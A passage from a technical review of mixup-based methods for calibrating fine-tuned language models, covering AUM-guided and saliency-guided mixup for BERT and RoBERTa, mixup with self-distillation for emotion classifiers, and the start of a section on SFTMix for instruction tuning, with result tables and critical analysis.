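Kong and colleagues paired each text with a random partner and moved it only slightly towards that partner. Park and Caragea went back to ordinary mixup, where the mixture can fall anywhere between two texts, but chose the partners instead of drawing them at random. They mixed texts that BERT or RoBERTa learned easily with texts that it learned slowly or not at all. Such a mixture should be of intermediate difficulty, and they expected training on it to teach the model to adjust its confidence to the difficulty of each input.

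### Area under the margin

To sort the training texts, Park and Caragea use a statistic that Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. After each epoch (one pass over the training data), an example's *margin* is the logit of its labelled class minus the largest other logit. The *area under the margin* (AUM) is the average margin over all $T$ epochs:

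$$M_t = z_y^{(t)} - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(t)}, \qquad \text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t$$

A positive margin means that the model predicts the labelled class, and a negative one means that it predicts another.

This example uses two sentence pairs from an inference task. The easy pair is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is playing an instrument", labeled entailment. The ambiguous pair is "A woman is sitting on a bench with a book" and "A woman is reading", labeled neutral, although some people would call it entailment. The table gives invented logits for three epochs, in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

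| Epoch | Easy pair | Margin | Ambiguous pair | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.6, −0.4, −1.5) | 3.0 | (1.2, 0.8, −0.7) | −0.4 |
| 2 | (4.3, −0.2, −2.2) | 4.5 | (0.9, 1.6, −0.9) | 0.7 |
| 3 | (5.2, −0.2, −2.6) | 5.4 | (1.1, 1.7, −1.0) | 0.6 |
| AUM | | 4.3 | | 0.3 |

Park and Caragea split the training set at the median AUM, which was 3.5 for BERT on SNLI. The easy pair would go into the high half and the ambiguous pair into the low half.

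Splitting at the median always produces two equal halves, however easy the data are. On SNLI, a pair with an average margin of 3 would count as hard, although with three classes a margin of 3 gives the labelled class a probability of at least 91%. The low-margin half therefore contains many texts that BERT classifies correctly and with high confidence.

It also contains wrong labels. If someone labels a picture of a bird as a dog, training on that picture raises its "dog" logit, but training on all the correctly labelled birds pushes the network towards "bird", so the margin stays small or negative. Pleiss and colleagues used low AUM to find and remove such examples. Removing 13% of CIFAR-100 cut one network's error by 1.2 percentage points. But AUM doesn't perfectly separate wrong labels from hard examples. When they gave 40% of the CIFAR-100 images random labels, up to 40% of the correctly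 labelled images also had a negative AUM.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) mapped four text datasets by how a model's predictions changed during training, and found that the hardest examples often had labelling errors. Park and Caragea keep all of these hard examples, so some easy texts are mixed with mislabelled ones. Another of their methods, described in *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), uses AUM to filter out probable labelling errors before mixing.

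### Two mixtures for every text

The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model once, record every margin, and split the training set at the median AUM.
2. In the main training run, compute the loss for each text $x$ and a "saliency map" $S$ from the gradient of that loss.
3. Compare $S$ with the maps of texts in the other half, using cosine similarity. Take the most similar text $x'$ and the most dissimilar text $x''$.
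4. Mix the final sentence vector of $x$ with that of $x'$, and separately with that of $x''$. Mix the labels in the same way, with weights from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) distribution.
5. Update the model on the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}(x) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}(x, x') + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}(x, x'').$$

The search takes a lot of compute if an implementation follows the formulas literally. Half of SNLI's training set is about 275,000 pairs, and their saliency maps change whenever the model's weights do, so keeping the maps current would mean running all of those pairs through the network at every update. Park and Caragea train on small batches but don't say whether they also restrict the search to a batch.

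Real texts account for 80% of the loss, so the labels are much less soft than in ordinary mixup. With random partners and three equally common classes, about 2% of the label would shift from the main class to the others on average, compared with 11% in ordinary mixup at the same α.

Mixing easy with hard texts could reduce overconfidence because it penalizes very large margins. If the model applies only a single matrix to the sentence vector, the logits of an equal mixture are the average of the two texts' logits. An equal mixture of the two pairs above, at epoch 3, has logits (3.15, 0.75, −1.8) and a 91% probability of entailment. But its label is half entailment and half neutral, so training pushes down the easy pair's large entailment logit. Leaving the third class aside, an equal mixture of texts from two classes fits its label only if both texts have the same margin.

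This reasoning holds only if the partners have different labels. When they share a label, the mixture keeps a one-hot label, and training on it increases the margins. The search doesn't exclude partners with the same label, and Park and Caragea don't report how many there were.

### What the saliency map measures

In SSMix, saliency is a property of words. Park and Caragea introduce saliency maps in similar terms, as showing how much each part of an input contributes to the decision, but they take the gradient with respect to the logits. The cross-entropy loss for a text with label $y$ is

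$$\mathcal{L} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is the probability $p_k$. The first term adds −1 for the labelled class and nothing for the others. The map is the absolute value of the result:

$$S_k = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}\right| = |p_k - y_k|$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The map has one entry per class, which is the size of the model's prediction error on that class. It has no entries for individual words.

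The table shows the maps of the two pairs at epoch 3 and of a third, invented pair that BERT partly confuses with neutral. The last column is the cosine similarity with the easy pair.

| Pair | Label | Probabilities | Saliency map | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | entailment | (0.995, 0.004, 0.000) | (0.005, 0.004, 0.000) | 1 |
| Book | neutral | (0.34, 0.62, 0.04) | (0.34, 0.38, 0.04) | 0.99 |
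| Third pair | contradiction | (0.02, 0.30, 0.68) | (0.02, 0.30, 0.32) | 0.54 |

Cosine similarity treats the guitar and book pairs as almost identical, although the error on the book pair is nearly 80 times as large. It ignores the length of the error vector, which reflects how wrong the model is, and compares only how the error is spread over the classes. The two pairs match because BERT splits its probability mainly between entailment and neutral in both cases. Their topic, wording and style don't directly affect the similarity.

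The similarity search matches the classes that the model confuses, but only the AUM split ensures that one text is easier than the other.

The comparison makes less sense for SWAG, where the four "classes" are the positions of the four possible sentence endings. Two maps are similar when the right ending and the most tempting wrong ones are in the same positions in both questions, but the order of the endings should have nothing to do with their content.

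With two classes, the comparison breaks down completely. If the labelled class has probability $p$, its error is $1-p$. The other class has probability $1-p$ and should have zero, so its error is also $1-p$. Every map is then

$$S = (1-p,\; 1-p).$$

All such vectors point in the same direction, so every pair of texts has a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The search therefore can't rank the texts by similarity, and its result depends on rounding errors or the order of the list. Label smoothing doesn't help, because the errors on the two classes still have the same size. Keeping the signs of the gradients would at least let the search distinguish the two labels.

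This affects Quora Question Pairs (QQP), one of the three training sets. The conclusion follows from the paper's formula, so it applies to the experiments only if the code uses the same formula. For instance, gradients with respect to token embeddings could give saliency maps that differ in direction.

### Three tasks, each with a second test domain

Park and Caragea used the datasets, splits and training settings of Desai and Durrett. For each task, they trained the model on one dataset and evaluated it on two test sets, one from the same source and one from another. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) lists the dataset sizes.

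| Task | Training data | Training examples | Classes | Test data from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | SNLI | 549,368 | 3 | MNLI |
| Paraphrase | QQP | 363,871 | 2 | TwitterPPDB |
| Commonsense | SWAG | 73,547 | 4 | HellaSWAG |

The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The task in TwitterPPDB is the same, but for pairs of tweets that share a link. Desai and Durrett split each dataset's development set in half, using one half to fit temperatures and the other for testing. The test sets have about 5,000 to 20,000 examples.

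The shifts differ greatly in severity. Plain BERT's accuracy falls by less than 3 points from QQP to TwitterPPDB, 17 points from SNLI to MNLI, and 45 points from SWAG to HellaSWAG. Calibration can be poor even when accuracy falls only slightly, as on TwitterPPDB, where BERT's ECE is 8.5%, up from 2.7% on QQP.

These training sets are far larger than those of Kong and colleagues, and plain BERT is much better calibrated on familiar data, so there is less miscalibration to correct.

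### Calibration before temperature scaling

The table gives ECE in percent without temperature scaling, averaged over five runs. "Guided mixup" is Park and Caragea's method. They took the results for plain training and label smoothing from Desai and Durrett.

| Model and training | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.49 | 7.09 | 8.51 | 12.62 |
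| BERT, label smoothing | 7.12 | 6.33 | 10.01 | 3.74 | 6.30 | 5.73 |
| BERT, input mixup | 7.73 | 9.04 | 7.08 | 19.51 | 11.70 | 10.93 |
| BERT, hidden-state mixup | 3.17 | 8.55 | 5.18 | 12.92 | 12.10 | 9.82 |
| BERT, guided mixup | 1.29 | 2.05 | 2.01 | 2.73 | 5.69 | 5.49 |
| BERT, guided mixup and label smoothing | 1.85 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 5.37 | 4.26 |
| RoBERTa, plain | 1.93 | 2.33 | 1.76 | 3.62 | 9.55 | 11.93 |
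| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 6.38 | 6.11 | 8.81 | 4.50 | 8.91 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa, input mixup | 7.67 | 3.41 | 3.60 | 16.85 | 11.03 | 7.02 |
| RoBERTa, hidden-state mixup | 7.32 | 3.54 | 1.68 | 19.78 | 7.18 | 5.63 |
| RoBERTa, guided mixup | 1.34 | 2.47 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 3.94 | 2.40 |
| RoBERTa, guided mixup and label smoothing | 1.28 | 2.18 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 3.96 | 1.86 |

In Park and Caragea's experiments, ordinary mixup mostly made calibration worse. Input mixup had a higher ECE than plain training in 10 of 12 comparisons, and hidden-state mixup in 8. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, both kinds reduced ECE in all six settings. The amount of training data could explain the difference, since mixup can cause underconfidence when examples are plentiful, as in the simple case Zhang, Deng and colleagues analysed. Tuning may matter too, because Kong and colleagues chose mixup's hyperparameters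 separately for each dataset, while Park and Caragea used α = 0.4 throughout.

It isn't clear that the calibration error of BERT with input mixup comes from underconfidence. The model gets 69.2% of MNLI right, with an ECE of 19.5%. If its confidence is consistently too low or consistently too high, it averages about 50% or about 89%. On SNLI, the same calculation gives 81% or 97%. Underconfidence on both datasets would mean that average confidence falls 31 points from SNLI to MNLI, while accuracy falls only 20. Overconfidence on both would mean a fall of 8 points, which is more typical of a domain shift. Park and Caragea suggest that blended word embeddings make poor training examples, but they don't report whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

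Guided mixup has a lower ECE than plain training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except RoBERTa on QQP. The gains are largest on out-of-domain data. RoBERTa's ECE falls from 9.6% to 3.9% on TwitterPPDB and from 11.9% to 2.4% on HellaSWAG.

Guided mixup improves BERT's ECE on both SWAG and HellaSWAG, and it does so without giving the model low confidence on everything, which can also lower ECE on HellaSWAG. Given its accuracy and ECE, BERT with guided mixup must have an average confidence of at least 77% on SWAG and between 29% and 40% on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing brings BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG almost as low, to 5.7%, but raises it to 10.0% on SWAG.

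The comparison of guided mixup and label smoothing is somewhat uneven. Desai and Durrett used a smoothing share of 0.1 throughout. Park and Caragea, when adding label smoothing to their own method, chose the share for each task from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 and smoothed only the labels of the mixtures. A smaller share might have done less damage on familiar data in plain training too.

Results varied considerably between runs. Over five runs on MNLI, guided BERT had a mean ECE of 2.73 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and guided RoBERTa had a mean of 1.41 with a standard deviation of 1.9. ECE can't be negative, so one of the five RoBERTa runs was probably much worse than the rest. Guided mixup's lead over plain training is more than twice its standard error in six cases: BERT on SNLI and the three other-domain sets, and RoBERTa on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG. On SWAG, QQP and RoBERTa's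 inference data, chance could account for the differences. Temperature scaling also shrinks many of the gaps in the table.

### Accuracy

The next table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and training | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | 90.0 | 90.3 | 79.4 | 73.5 | 87.6 | 34.5 |
| BERT, input mixup | 88.8 | 89.1 | 75.0 | 69.2 | 87.5 | 33.2 |
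| BERT, hidden-state mixup | 86.4 | 89.4 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 86.5 | 34.6 |
| BERT, guided mixup | 90.0 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 88.0 | 34.6 |
| RoBERTa, plain | 91.2 | 91.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 86.7 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa, input mixup | 90.6 | 89.2 | 79.9 | 75.7 | 84.7 | 40.9 |
| RoBERTa, hidden-state mixup | 90.3 | 89.5 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 86.0 | 41.6 |
| RoBERTa, guided mixup | 91.6 | 89.2 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 41.0 |

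Guided mixup keeps BERT within half a point of plain training on every dataset. RoBERTa loses 1.9 points on QQP and up to one point on three other datasets. Its calibration on QQP doesn't improve either. Label smoothing alone lowers BERT's score on SWAG by 4.5 points.

Ordinary hidden-state mixup lowers BERT's accuracy by a surprising 3.6 points on SNLI and 6.9 on MNLI. Park and Caragea suggest manifold intrusion as a cause. But mixup caused no such drop in *Mixup-Transformer* or in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, where training began with a stage without mixup. Park and Caragea don't describe such a stage for ordinary mixup or say how much of its loss comes from real texts. Guided mixup takes 80% of its loss from real texts, so its lead over ordinary mixup may partly reflect this difference rather than a better choice of partners. Its lead over plain training doesn't depend on how well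 they set up ordinary mixup.

### Removing one component at a time

Park and Caragea tested four reduced versions of the method. One replaced the AUM split with random halves of the training set and kept the saliency search. Another kept the AUM split but drew two random partners from the other half instead of using saliency. The remaining two dropped either the most dissimilar or the most similar partner. The table gives ECE in percent without temperature scaling.

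| Model and version | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full method | 1.85 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 5.37 | 4.26 |
| BERT, no AUM | 2.74 | 4.43 | 2.15 | 7.74 | 9.08 | 11.45 |
| BERT, no saliency | 2.34 | 5.97 | 4.19 | 9.51 | 6.03 | 7.91 |
| BERT, no dissimilar partner | 0.60 | 1.51 | 4.33 | 4.91 | 8.33 | 12.60 |
| BERT, no similar partner | 3.76 | 2.88 | 5.58 | 8.38 | 7.67 | 18.91 |
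| RoBERTa, full method | 1.28 | 2.18 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 3.96 | 1.86 |
| RoBERTa, no AUM | 5.18 | 3.59 | 2.31 | 11.29 | 8.09 | 12.46 |
| RoBERTa, no saliency | 2.91 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 4.80 | 6.92 | 6.82 |
| RoBERTa, no dissimilar partner | 2.01 | 2.98 | 2.52 | 6.69 | 5.17 | 11.39 |
| RoBERTa, no similar partner | 2.69 | 5.14 | 3.10 | 2.01 | 10.43 | 7.87 |

The rows for the full method match the results with label smoothing in the main table, not those for guided mixup alone. The reduced versions presumably use label smoothing too, although the paper doesn't say so.

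Removing either AUM or the similar partner raises ECE in all 12 comparisons. Removing saliency raises it in 11, and removing the dissimilar partner raises it in 10. The version without saliency mixes sentence vectors with random partners, as ordinary mixup does, but keeps the AUM split and, presumably, the loss weights. It has a lower ECE than hidden-state mixup with label smoothing in 9 of 12 comparisons, so part of guided mixup's lead over ordinary mixup does not come from saliency.

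Park and Caragea argue that mixing an example with the most similar text produces something that resembles familiar data and so improves calibration on such data, while mixing it with the most dissimilar text imitates data from another domain. Averaging the changes over both models gives a simple test of this explanation.

| Component removed | Average rise in ECE on familiar data | Average rise in ECE in other domains |
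|---|---|---|
| AUM split | 1.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Saliency search | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Dissimilar partner | 0.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Similar partner | 2.2 points | 6.0 points |

Dissimilar partners matter mainly on out-of-domain data, as Park and Caragea expected. Without them, BERT's ECE on SNLI even improves to 0.60%, roughly what a perfectly calibrated model would show from sampling noise alone on a test set of about 4,900 pairs. But removing them raises its ECE on HellaSWAG to 12.60%, almost the same as plain BERT's.

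The results for similar partners don't fit the explanation. Removing them does more damage in other domains than on familiar data, and in those other domains it does more damage on average than removing dissimilar partners. Without similar partners, BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG reaches 18.91%, far worse than with plain training.

The mechanism is also doubtful. Both partners come from the training set, so neither contains text from another domain. If the saliency map is the prediction error, a dissimilar partner in SNLI is just a sentence pair on which the model confuses different classes. Mixing with such a partner might still help on MNLI, but it has little to do with MNLI's wider range of genres.

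Park and Caragea don't report the variation between runs for the reduced versions, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret. The large increases in other domains are more convincing, particularly those from removing AUM, which occur for both models on all three datasets.

QQP has only two classes, so the saliency formula makes every text equally similar to every other, and it shouldn't matter whether the method drops the "similar" or the "dissimilar" partner. Yet BERT's ECE is 2.88% without the similar partner and 1.51% without the dissimilar one, and RoBERTa's is 5.14% and 2.98%. Replacing the saliency search with random partners should also matter little, but it raises BERT's ECE from 1.70% to 5.97% and lowers RoBERTa's from 2.18% to 0.98%. The code may compute saliency differently from the paper, or the way it breaks ties may favour certain texts. If neither is the case,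 these differences reflect variation between runs, and differences of similar size on the other datasets would deserve equal caution.

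## Mixup for emotion classifiers and distilled models

Mixed labels are easier to justify for emotion classification than for many other tasks, because a single text can express two emotions and annotators often disagree about the label. Petre-Vlad, Caragea and Hristea (2025), in *Model Calibration for Emotion Detection*, give the example "I have a certification exam coming up and I think I'll do well!" Its label is anticipation, but their model predicted joy with 81% confidence. If half of all readers would choose joy and half anticipation, the best label would give each emotion 0.5. A model could then be right only about half the time on such texts, so 81% would be too confident whichever emotion it chose. Chidambaram and Ge proved that mixup can do better than temperature scaling at any temperature when classes overlap in this way.

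Mixup, though, gives that label to a blend of one joyful text and one expectant text, not to the exam text itself. Random pairing also blends joy with disgust, a combination that few real texts express. Some of the ambiguity is also missing from the datasets, because Petre-Vlad and colleagues grouped fine-grained labels into a few basic emotions, so that "nostalgic" became sadness and "anxious" became anticipation, and removed Reddit comments that still had more than one label.

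### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Hosseini and Caragea (2022), in *Calibrating Student Models for Emotion-related Tasks*, combined mixup with *knowledge distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the probabilities of another (the teacher). The student also learns from the ordinary labels. With $w$ as the weight of the labels, its loss for one text is

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\log p_y(x) + (1-w)\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p(x)\bigr).$$

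This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal $w\,y + (1-w)\,p^{\text{teacher}}$. Suppose the teacher gives the exam text 0.6 for anticipation, 0.3 for joy and 0.1 for trust. With $w = 0.5$, the student's target is 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Distillation gives a real text a soft label without any blending. Unlike in label smoothing, the label depends on the text. But if the teacher gives one emotion a probability of 0.99 for every text, the student's targets are hardly softer than the original labels.

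Hosseini and Caragea used mixup only to train the teacher. The student sees only real texts, so mixup affects its loss only through $p^{\text{teacher}}$.

They chose the pairs from a preliminary training run. For each text, they recorded the probability of the labelled class after every epoch and calculated its mean and standard deviation. The table shows three invented texts.

| Type of text | Probability of the label over three epochs | Mean | Standard deviation |
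|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.75, 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Hard | 0.05, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The method divides the training set into equal thirds of easy, ambiguous and hard texts. It mixes the final sentence vectors of random easy and ambiguous texts, with weights drawn from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) distribution. Hard texts stay in training but not in the mixtures, which should keep many wrong labels out of the mixtures. A split into two halves would let those labels in.

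### Results on emotion, sentiment and empathy

Hosseini and Caragea fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each on a second domain:

- **Emotion:** They trained on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, with six emotions and a neutral class, and also tested on Meld, dialogue from the television series *Friends*.
- **Sentiment:** They trained on Yelp reviews and also tested on the film reviews in SST-2.
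- **Empathy:** They trained on EPITOME, which marks whether a message communicates empathy, and also tested on NewsEmpathy, a set of reactions to news stories.

In their main experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture, a set-up called *self-distillation*. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | GoEmotions | Yelp | EPITOME | Meld | SST-2 | NewsEmpathy |
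|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.15 | 1.23 | 4.08 | 5.52 | 3.05 | 6.71 |
| Random mixup | 2.31 | 1.28 | 4.19 | 5.65 | 3.13 | 6.82 |
| Easy–ambiguous mixup | 1.57 | 0.32 | 2.61 | 2.20 | 1.92 | 3.12 |
| Student of plain teacher | 1.78 | 0.55 | 2.93 | 5.34 | 2.51 | 4.32 |
| Student of random-mixup teacher | 1.85 | 0.75 | 3.46 | 5.62 | 2.66 | 4.69 |
| Student of easy–ambiguous teacher | 1.30 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 2.29 |

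On GoEmotions and Yelp, distillation from a plain teacher produces most of the improvement. On Meld, it barely helps, while easy–ambiguous mixup cuts ECE by more than half with or without distillation. The pattern is the same for BERT, but the gain on Meld is smaller, with ECE falling from 6.2% to 4.6%.

Students distilled from a random-mixup teacher were slightly worse calibrated than those distilled from a plain teacher in all 12 comparisons across BERT and RoBERTa. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but they agree with earlier research on images. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) reports that this earlier research found mixup makes a teacher's outputs too smooth to be good training signals.

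A student can also benefit from a better calibrated teacher with a different architecture. A BERT student distilled from a RoBERTa teacher trained with easy–ambiguous mixup had lower ECE on all six test sets than one distilled from a BERT teacher trained the same way.

The accuracy gains are surprisingly large. Distillation from the easy–ambiguous teacher raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 68.3% to 72.6% on GoEmotions and from 42.2% to 50.0% on Meld. Distillation from a plain teacher added only about half a point on each dataset. In Park and Caragea's experiments, by contrast, mixing easy and hard texts left accuracy about the same or lowered it.

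Plain RoBERTa is also unusually well calibrated on Meld for such a large domain shift. Its accuracy there is 26 points lower than on GoEmotions, but its ECE is 5.5%, so its average confidence is at most 48%. Hosseini and Caragea tested temperature scaling only together with label smoothing, so we can't tell from these results what temperature scaling alone would have done.

### Mixing the student's examples

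Mixup can also be built directly into the distillation loss by training the student on mixed examples. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) does this for images, using distillation to improve accuracy and mixup to improve calibration.

Medina and colleagues tested a similar approach with four image classifiers as teachers. The teachers had to classify mixed images for the student, although they hadn't trained on any. On CIFAR-100, adding mixup to distillation lowered the student's ECE with three of the teachers, at best from 4.0% to 2.0%. With the weakest teacher, ECE rose from 3.1% to 3.6%. The student's accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.5 points with all four teachers.

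On ImageNet, the students of the three stronger teachers had an ECE of about 4%, compared with 12.7% for a network trained without a teacher. The weakest teacher's student had an ECE of 19.4%. Medina and colleagues don't report distillation without mixup on ImageNet, so we don't know how much of the change is due to mixup.

They also claim a tenfold reduction in ECE on CIFAR-10, based on an ECE of 10.7% for the network without a teacher. That figure can't be right, because the network had 96.4% accuracy and 98.6% average confidence, which limits its ECE to about 5%. Overconfidence can contribute at most the 3.6% error rate, and underconfidence at most the 1.4% gap between average confidence and 100%.

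### Repeated distillation with a fitted temperature

Petre-Vlad and colleagues repeated self-distillation over several generations of RoBERTa and adjusted each teacher's confidence before the next student learned from it. The method works as follows:

1. Train the first teacher with Park and Caragea's guided mixup, but split the training set by the average probability of the label instead of AUM.
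2. Try temperatures from 0.01 to 5 and keep the one that gives the teacher the lowest ECE on held-out texts from the training domain.
3. Train a new RoBERTa on the labels and the teacher's rescaled probabilities, gradually shifting the weight from the teacher to the labels.
4. Use this student as the next teacher and return to step 2, up to the fourth generation.

The temperature is "dynamic" because each generation gets its own. Mixup is used only for the first teacher. The mixing weights come from a Beta(5, 5) distribution, so when two texts have different labels, the larger share averages only 0.62, versus 0.84 in Hosseini and Caragea's experiments.

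Petre-Vlad and colleagues used GoEmotions without the neutral class (27,963 training texts), descriptions of emotional situations from Empathetic Dialogues (19,221), and ISEAR, a set of reports about emotional events (3,837). The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | GoEmotions | Empathetic Dialogues | ISEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.65 | 5.52 | 9.12 |
| Plain, with temperature | 1.70 | 1.96 | 4.00 |
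| Guided mixup | 6.13 | 3.65 | 7.87 |
| Guided mixup, with temperature | 2.96 | 2.12 | 3.77 |
| Repeated distillation, with temperature | 1.50 | 1.91 | 3.57 |
| The same, first teacher with random mixup | 1.56 | 1.90 | 3.13 |
| The same, first teacher with guided mixup | 1.44 | 1.81 | 3.13 |

The full method, in the last row, has the lowest ECE on every dataset, tied with random mixup on ISEAR. But most of the improvement over plain training comes from the temperature. Guided mixup lowers the ECE of repeated distillation by only 0.06, 0.10 and 0.44 points, and chance could explain all three differences. It also raises macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each emotion, by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 points, but without distillation it lowers macro F1 on all three datasets.

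The results also depend on the generation. The main comparison uses, for each method, the generation with the highest F1 score on the in-domain test set. Guided mixup lowers ECE in only 6 of the 12 same-generation comparisons, which cover four generations on each of three datasets. It helps on all three datasets in the fourth generation but on only one in each earlier generation. This is odd, because the fourth generation is the furthest removed from the only model trained on mixtures.

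Petre-Vlad and colleagues also reran the 2022 method and got much weaker results. On GoEmotions, easy–ambiguous mixup lowered RoBERTa's ECE only from 5.65% to 4.89% and cut its macro F1 from 72.7% to 69.0%. Adding one generation of distillation gave an ECE of 5.08%. Four generations of distillation from a plain teacher, without a temperature, lowered ECE to 5.39% at best. In the original experiments, a single generation had reduced ECE from 4.15% to 1.78%.

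The rerun wasn't an exact replication because it left out the neutral class, apparently used the stronger mixing weights, and trained on only 66% of the data, whereas Hosseini and Caragea say they kept all the original texts. When Petre-Vlad and colleagues mixed easy and ambiguous texts from the full dataset, macro F1 recovered to 71.4%, but ECE was 5.43%, close to that of plain training. The large gains from 2022 therefore need independent confirmation.

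### Training on texts from the new domain

Petre-Vlad and colleagues paired each training set with a second domain: everyday conversations from DailyDialog, tweets from SSEC, and sentences from Emotion-Stimulus. After distillation, they trained the models for four more epochs on 3% of the new domain's labelled data and on mixtures of those texts with random ambiguous texts from the original domain, so the new domain was not entirely unseen. For Emotion-Stimulus, 3% of the whole dataset would be about 66 sentences.

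The mixtures could help the model connect the two domains, since each combines a text from the new domain with a text from the old domain that was difficult for the model. The table gives macro F1 and ECE in percent.

| Training method | DailyDialog F1 | DailyDialog ECE | SSEC F1 | SSEC ECE | Emotion-Stimulus F1 | Emotion-Stimulus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no texts from the new domain | 47.6 | 14.6 | 38.9 | 16.3 | 63.6 | 8.2 |
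| Plain, then new-domain training | 56.4 | 11.1 | 42.6 | 16.3 | 79.7 | 5.3 |
| Repeated distillation, then new-domain training | 56.1 | 11.2 | 42.6 | 14.6 | 79.9 | 5.9 |
| The same, first teacher with guided mixup | 57.2 | 10.3 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 82.8 | 4.1 |

A few labelled texts from the new domain raise even plain RoBERTa's F1 on Emotion-Stimulus by 16 points. They also account for most of the total reduction in ECE on DailyDialog and Emotion-Stimulus, but hardly change ECE on SSEC.

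Using guided mixup for the first teacher helps more consistently here than on familiar data. It lowers ECE in all 12 comparisons between models of the same generation, although the comparisons aren't independent, because each generation learns from the one before. In the table, only the reduction on Emotion-Stimulus is more than twice its standard error. Random mixup also lowers ECE in 9 of the 12 comparisons, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on choosing the partners.

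The effect of the final mixing step is unknown. Petre-Vlad and colleagues describe it as part of the extra training for all the models and don't report a run on the same new texts without mixing.

These results also can't be compared fairly with those of Park and Caragea or Hosseini and Caragea, whose models saw no labelled texts from the new domain before the test. The extra training on these texts can teach a model the domain's vocabulary and how common each emotion is there. This approach is useful when someone can label a sample in advance, but the results don't show how the model would behave after an unexpected shift. Someone with those labels could also use them to fit a new temperature, which the paper doesn't test.

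The comparison with larger language models is unequal for the same reason. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 received only instructions and two examples of each emotion, and had to give its confidence as a number in its answer. Its F1 scores were 58.9%, 43.3% and 69.7%, well above those of RoBERTa without texts from the new domain. The full method scored higher than Gemma on SSEC and Emotion-Stimulus only after the extra training. But Gemma's stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 37.8% on SSEC.

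When labels are scarce, the model can also label some of the training data itself. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) mixes labelled images with model-labelled images of the opposite difficulty, easy with hard and hard with easy. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labelled images per class, this reduced the ECE of a standard semi-supervised method from 21.2% to 12.7%, while random mixup reduced it to 14.8%.

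## Mixup in the fine-tuning of large language models

A BERT classifier makes one choice per text, from a small set of classes. A language model that generates text makes a choice at every position, and its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. Models usually learn to answer requests through *instruction tuning*, which means fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction $x$ and a desired response $y$. Training minimises the cross-entropy summed over the response's $N$ tokens:

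$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

During fine-tuning, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, describe this as a separate classification problem at each position. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each problem has about 256,000 classes.

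Mixing two responses therefore requires a mixed label at every position. Suppose one instruction is to correct "He go home" and another is to name a tea shop. The table shows the two responses mixed with a weight of 0.7 on the first, counting each word as one token.

| Position | First response | Second response | Mixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He | Try | 0.7 He, 0.3 Try |
| 2 | went | Leaf | 0.7 went, 0.3 Leaf |
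| 3 | home | and | 0.7 home, 0.3 and |
| 4 | (end) | Kettle | 0.7 end, 0.3 Kettle |
| 5 | | today | none |

Mixing a joyful text with an expectant one combines two answers to the same question, namely which emotion the text expresses. Mixing two responses token by token pairs "Went" with "Leaf" only because both come second, even though they are answers to different questions. The longer response also has tokens with no partner, so a method must either pad the shorter response or ignore the rest of the longer one.

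*The Art of Mixology* (2026), which uses mixup to hide private text, describes another difficulty. Each prediction depends on the text before it, so if a model generates from blended hidden states, the two contexts contaminate each other at every later step. The paper gives this as the reason mixup "remains less explored for text generation".

### How SFTMix works

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SFTMix*, avoid blended contexts by mixing only the final hidden states, and only during training. Xiao and colleagues published the method at the ACL conference in July 2026. It works as follows:

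1. Fine-tune a reference model in the ordinary way and save several checkpoints.
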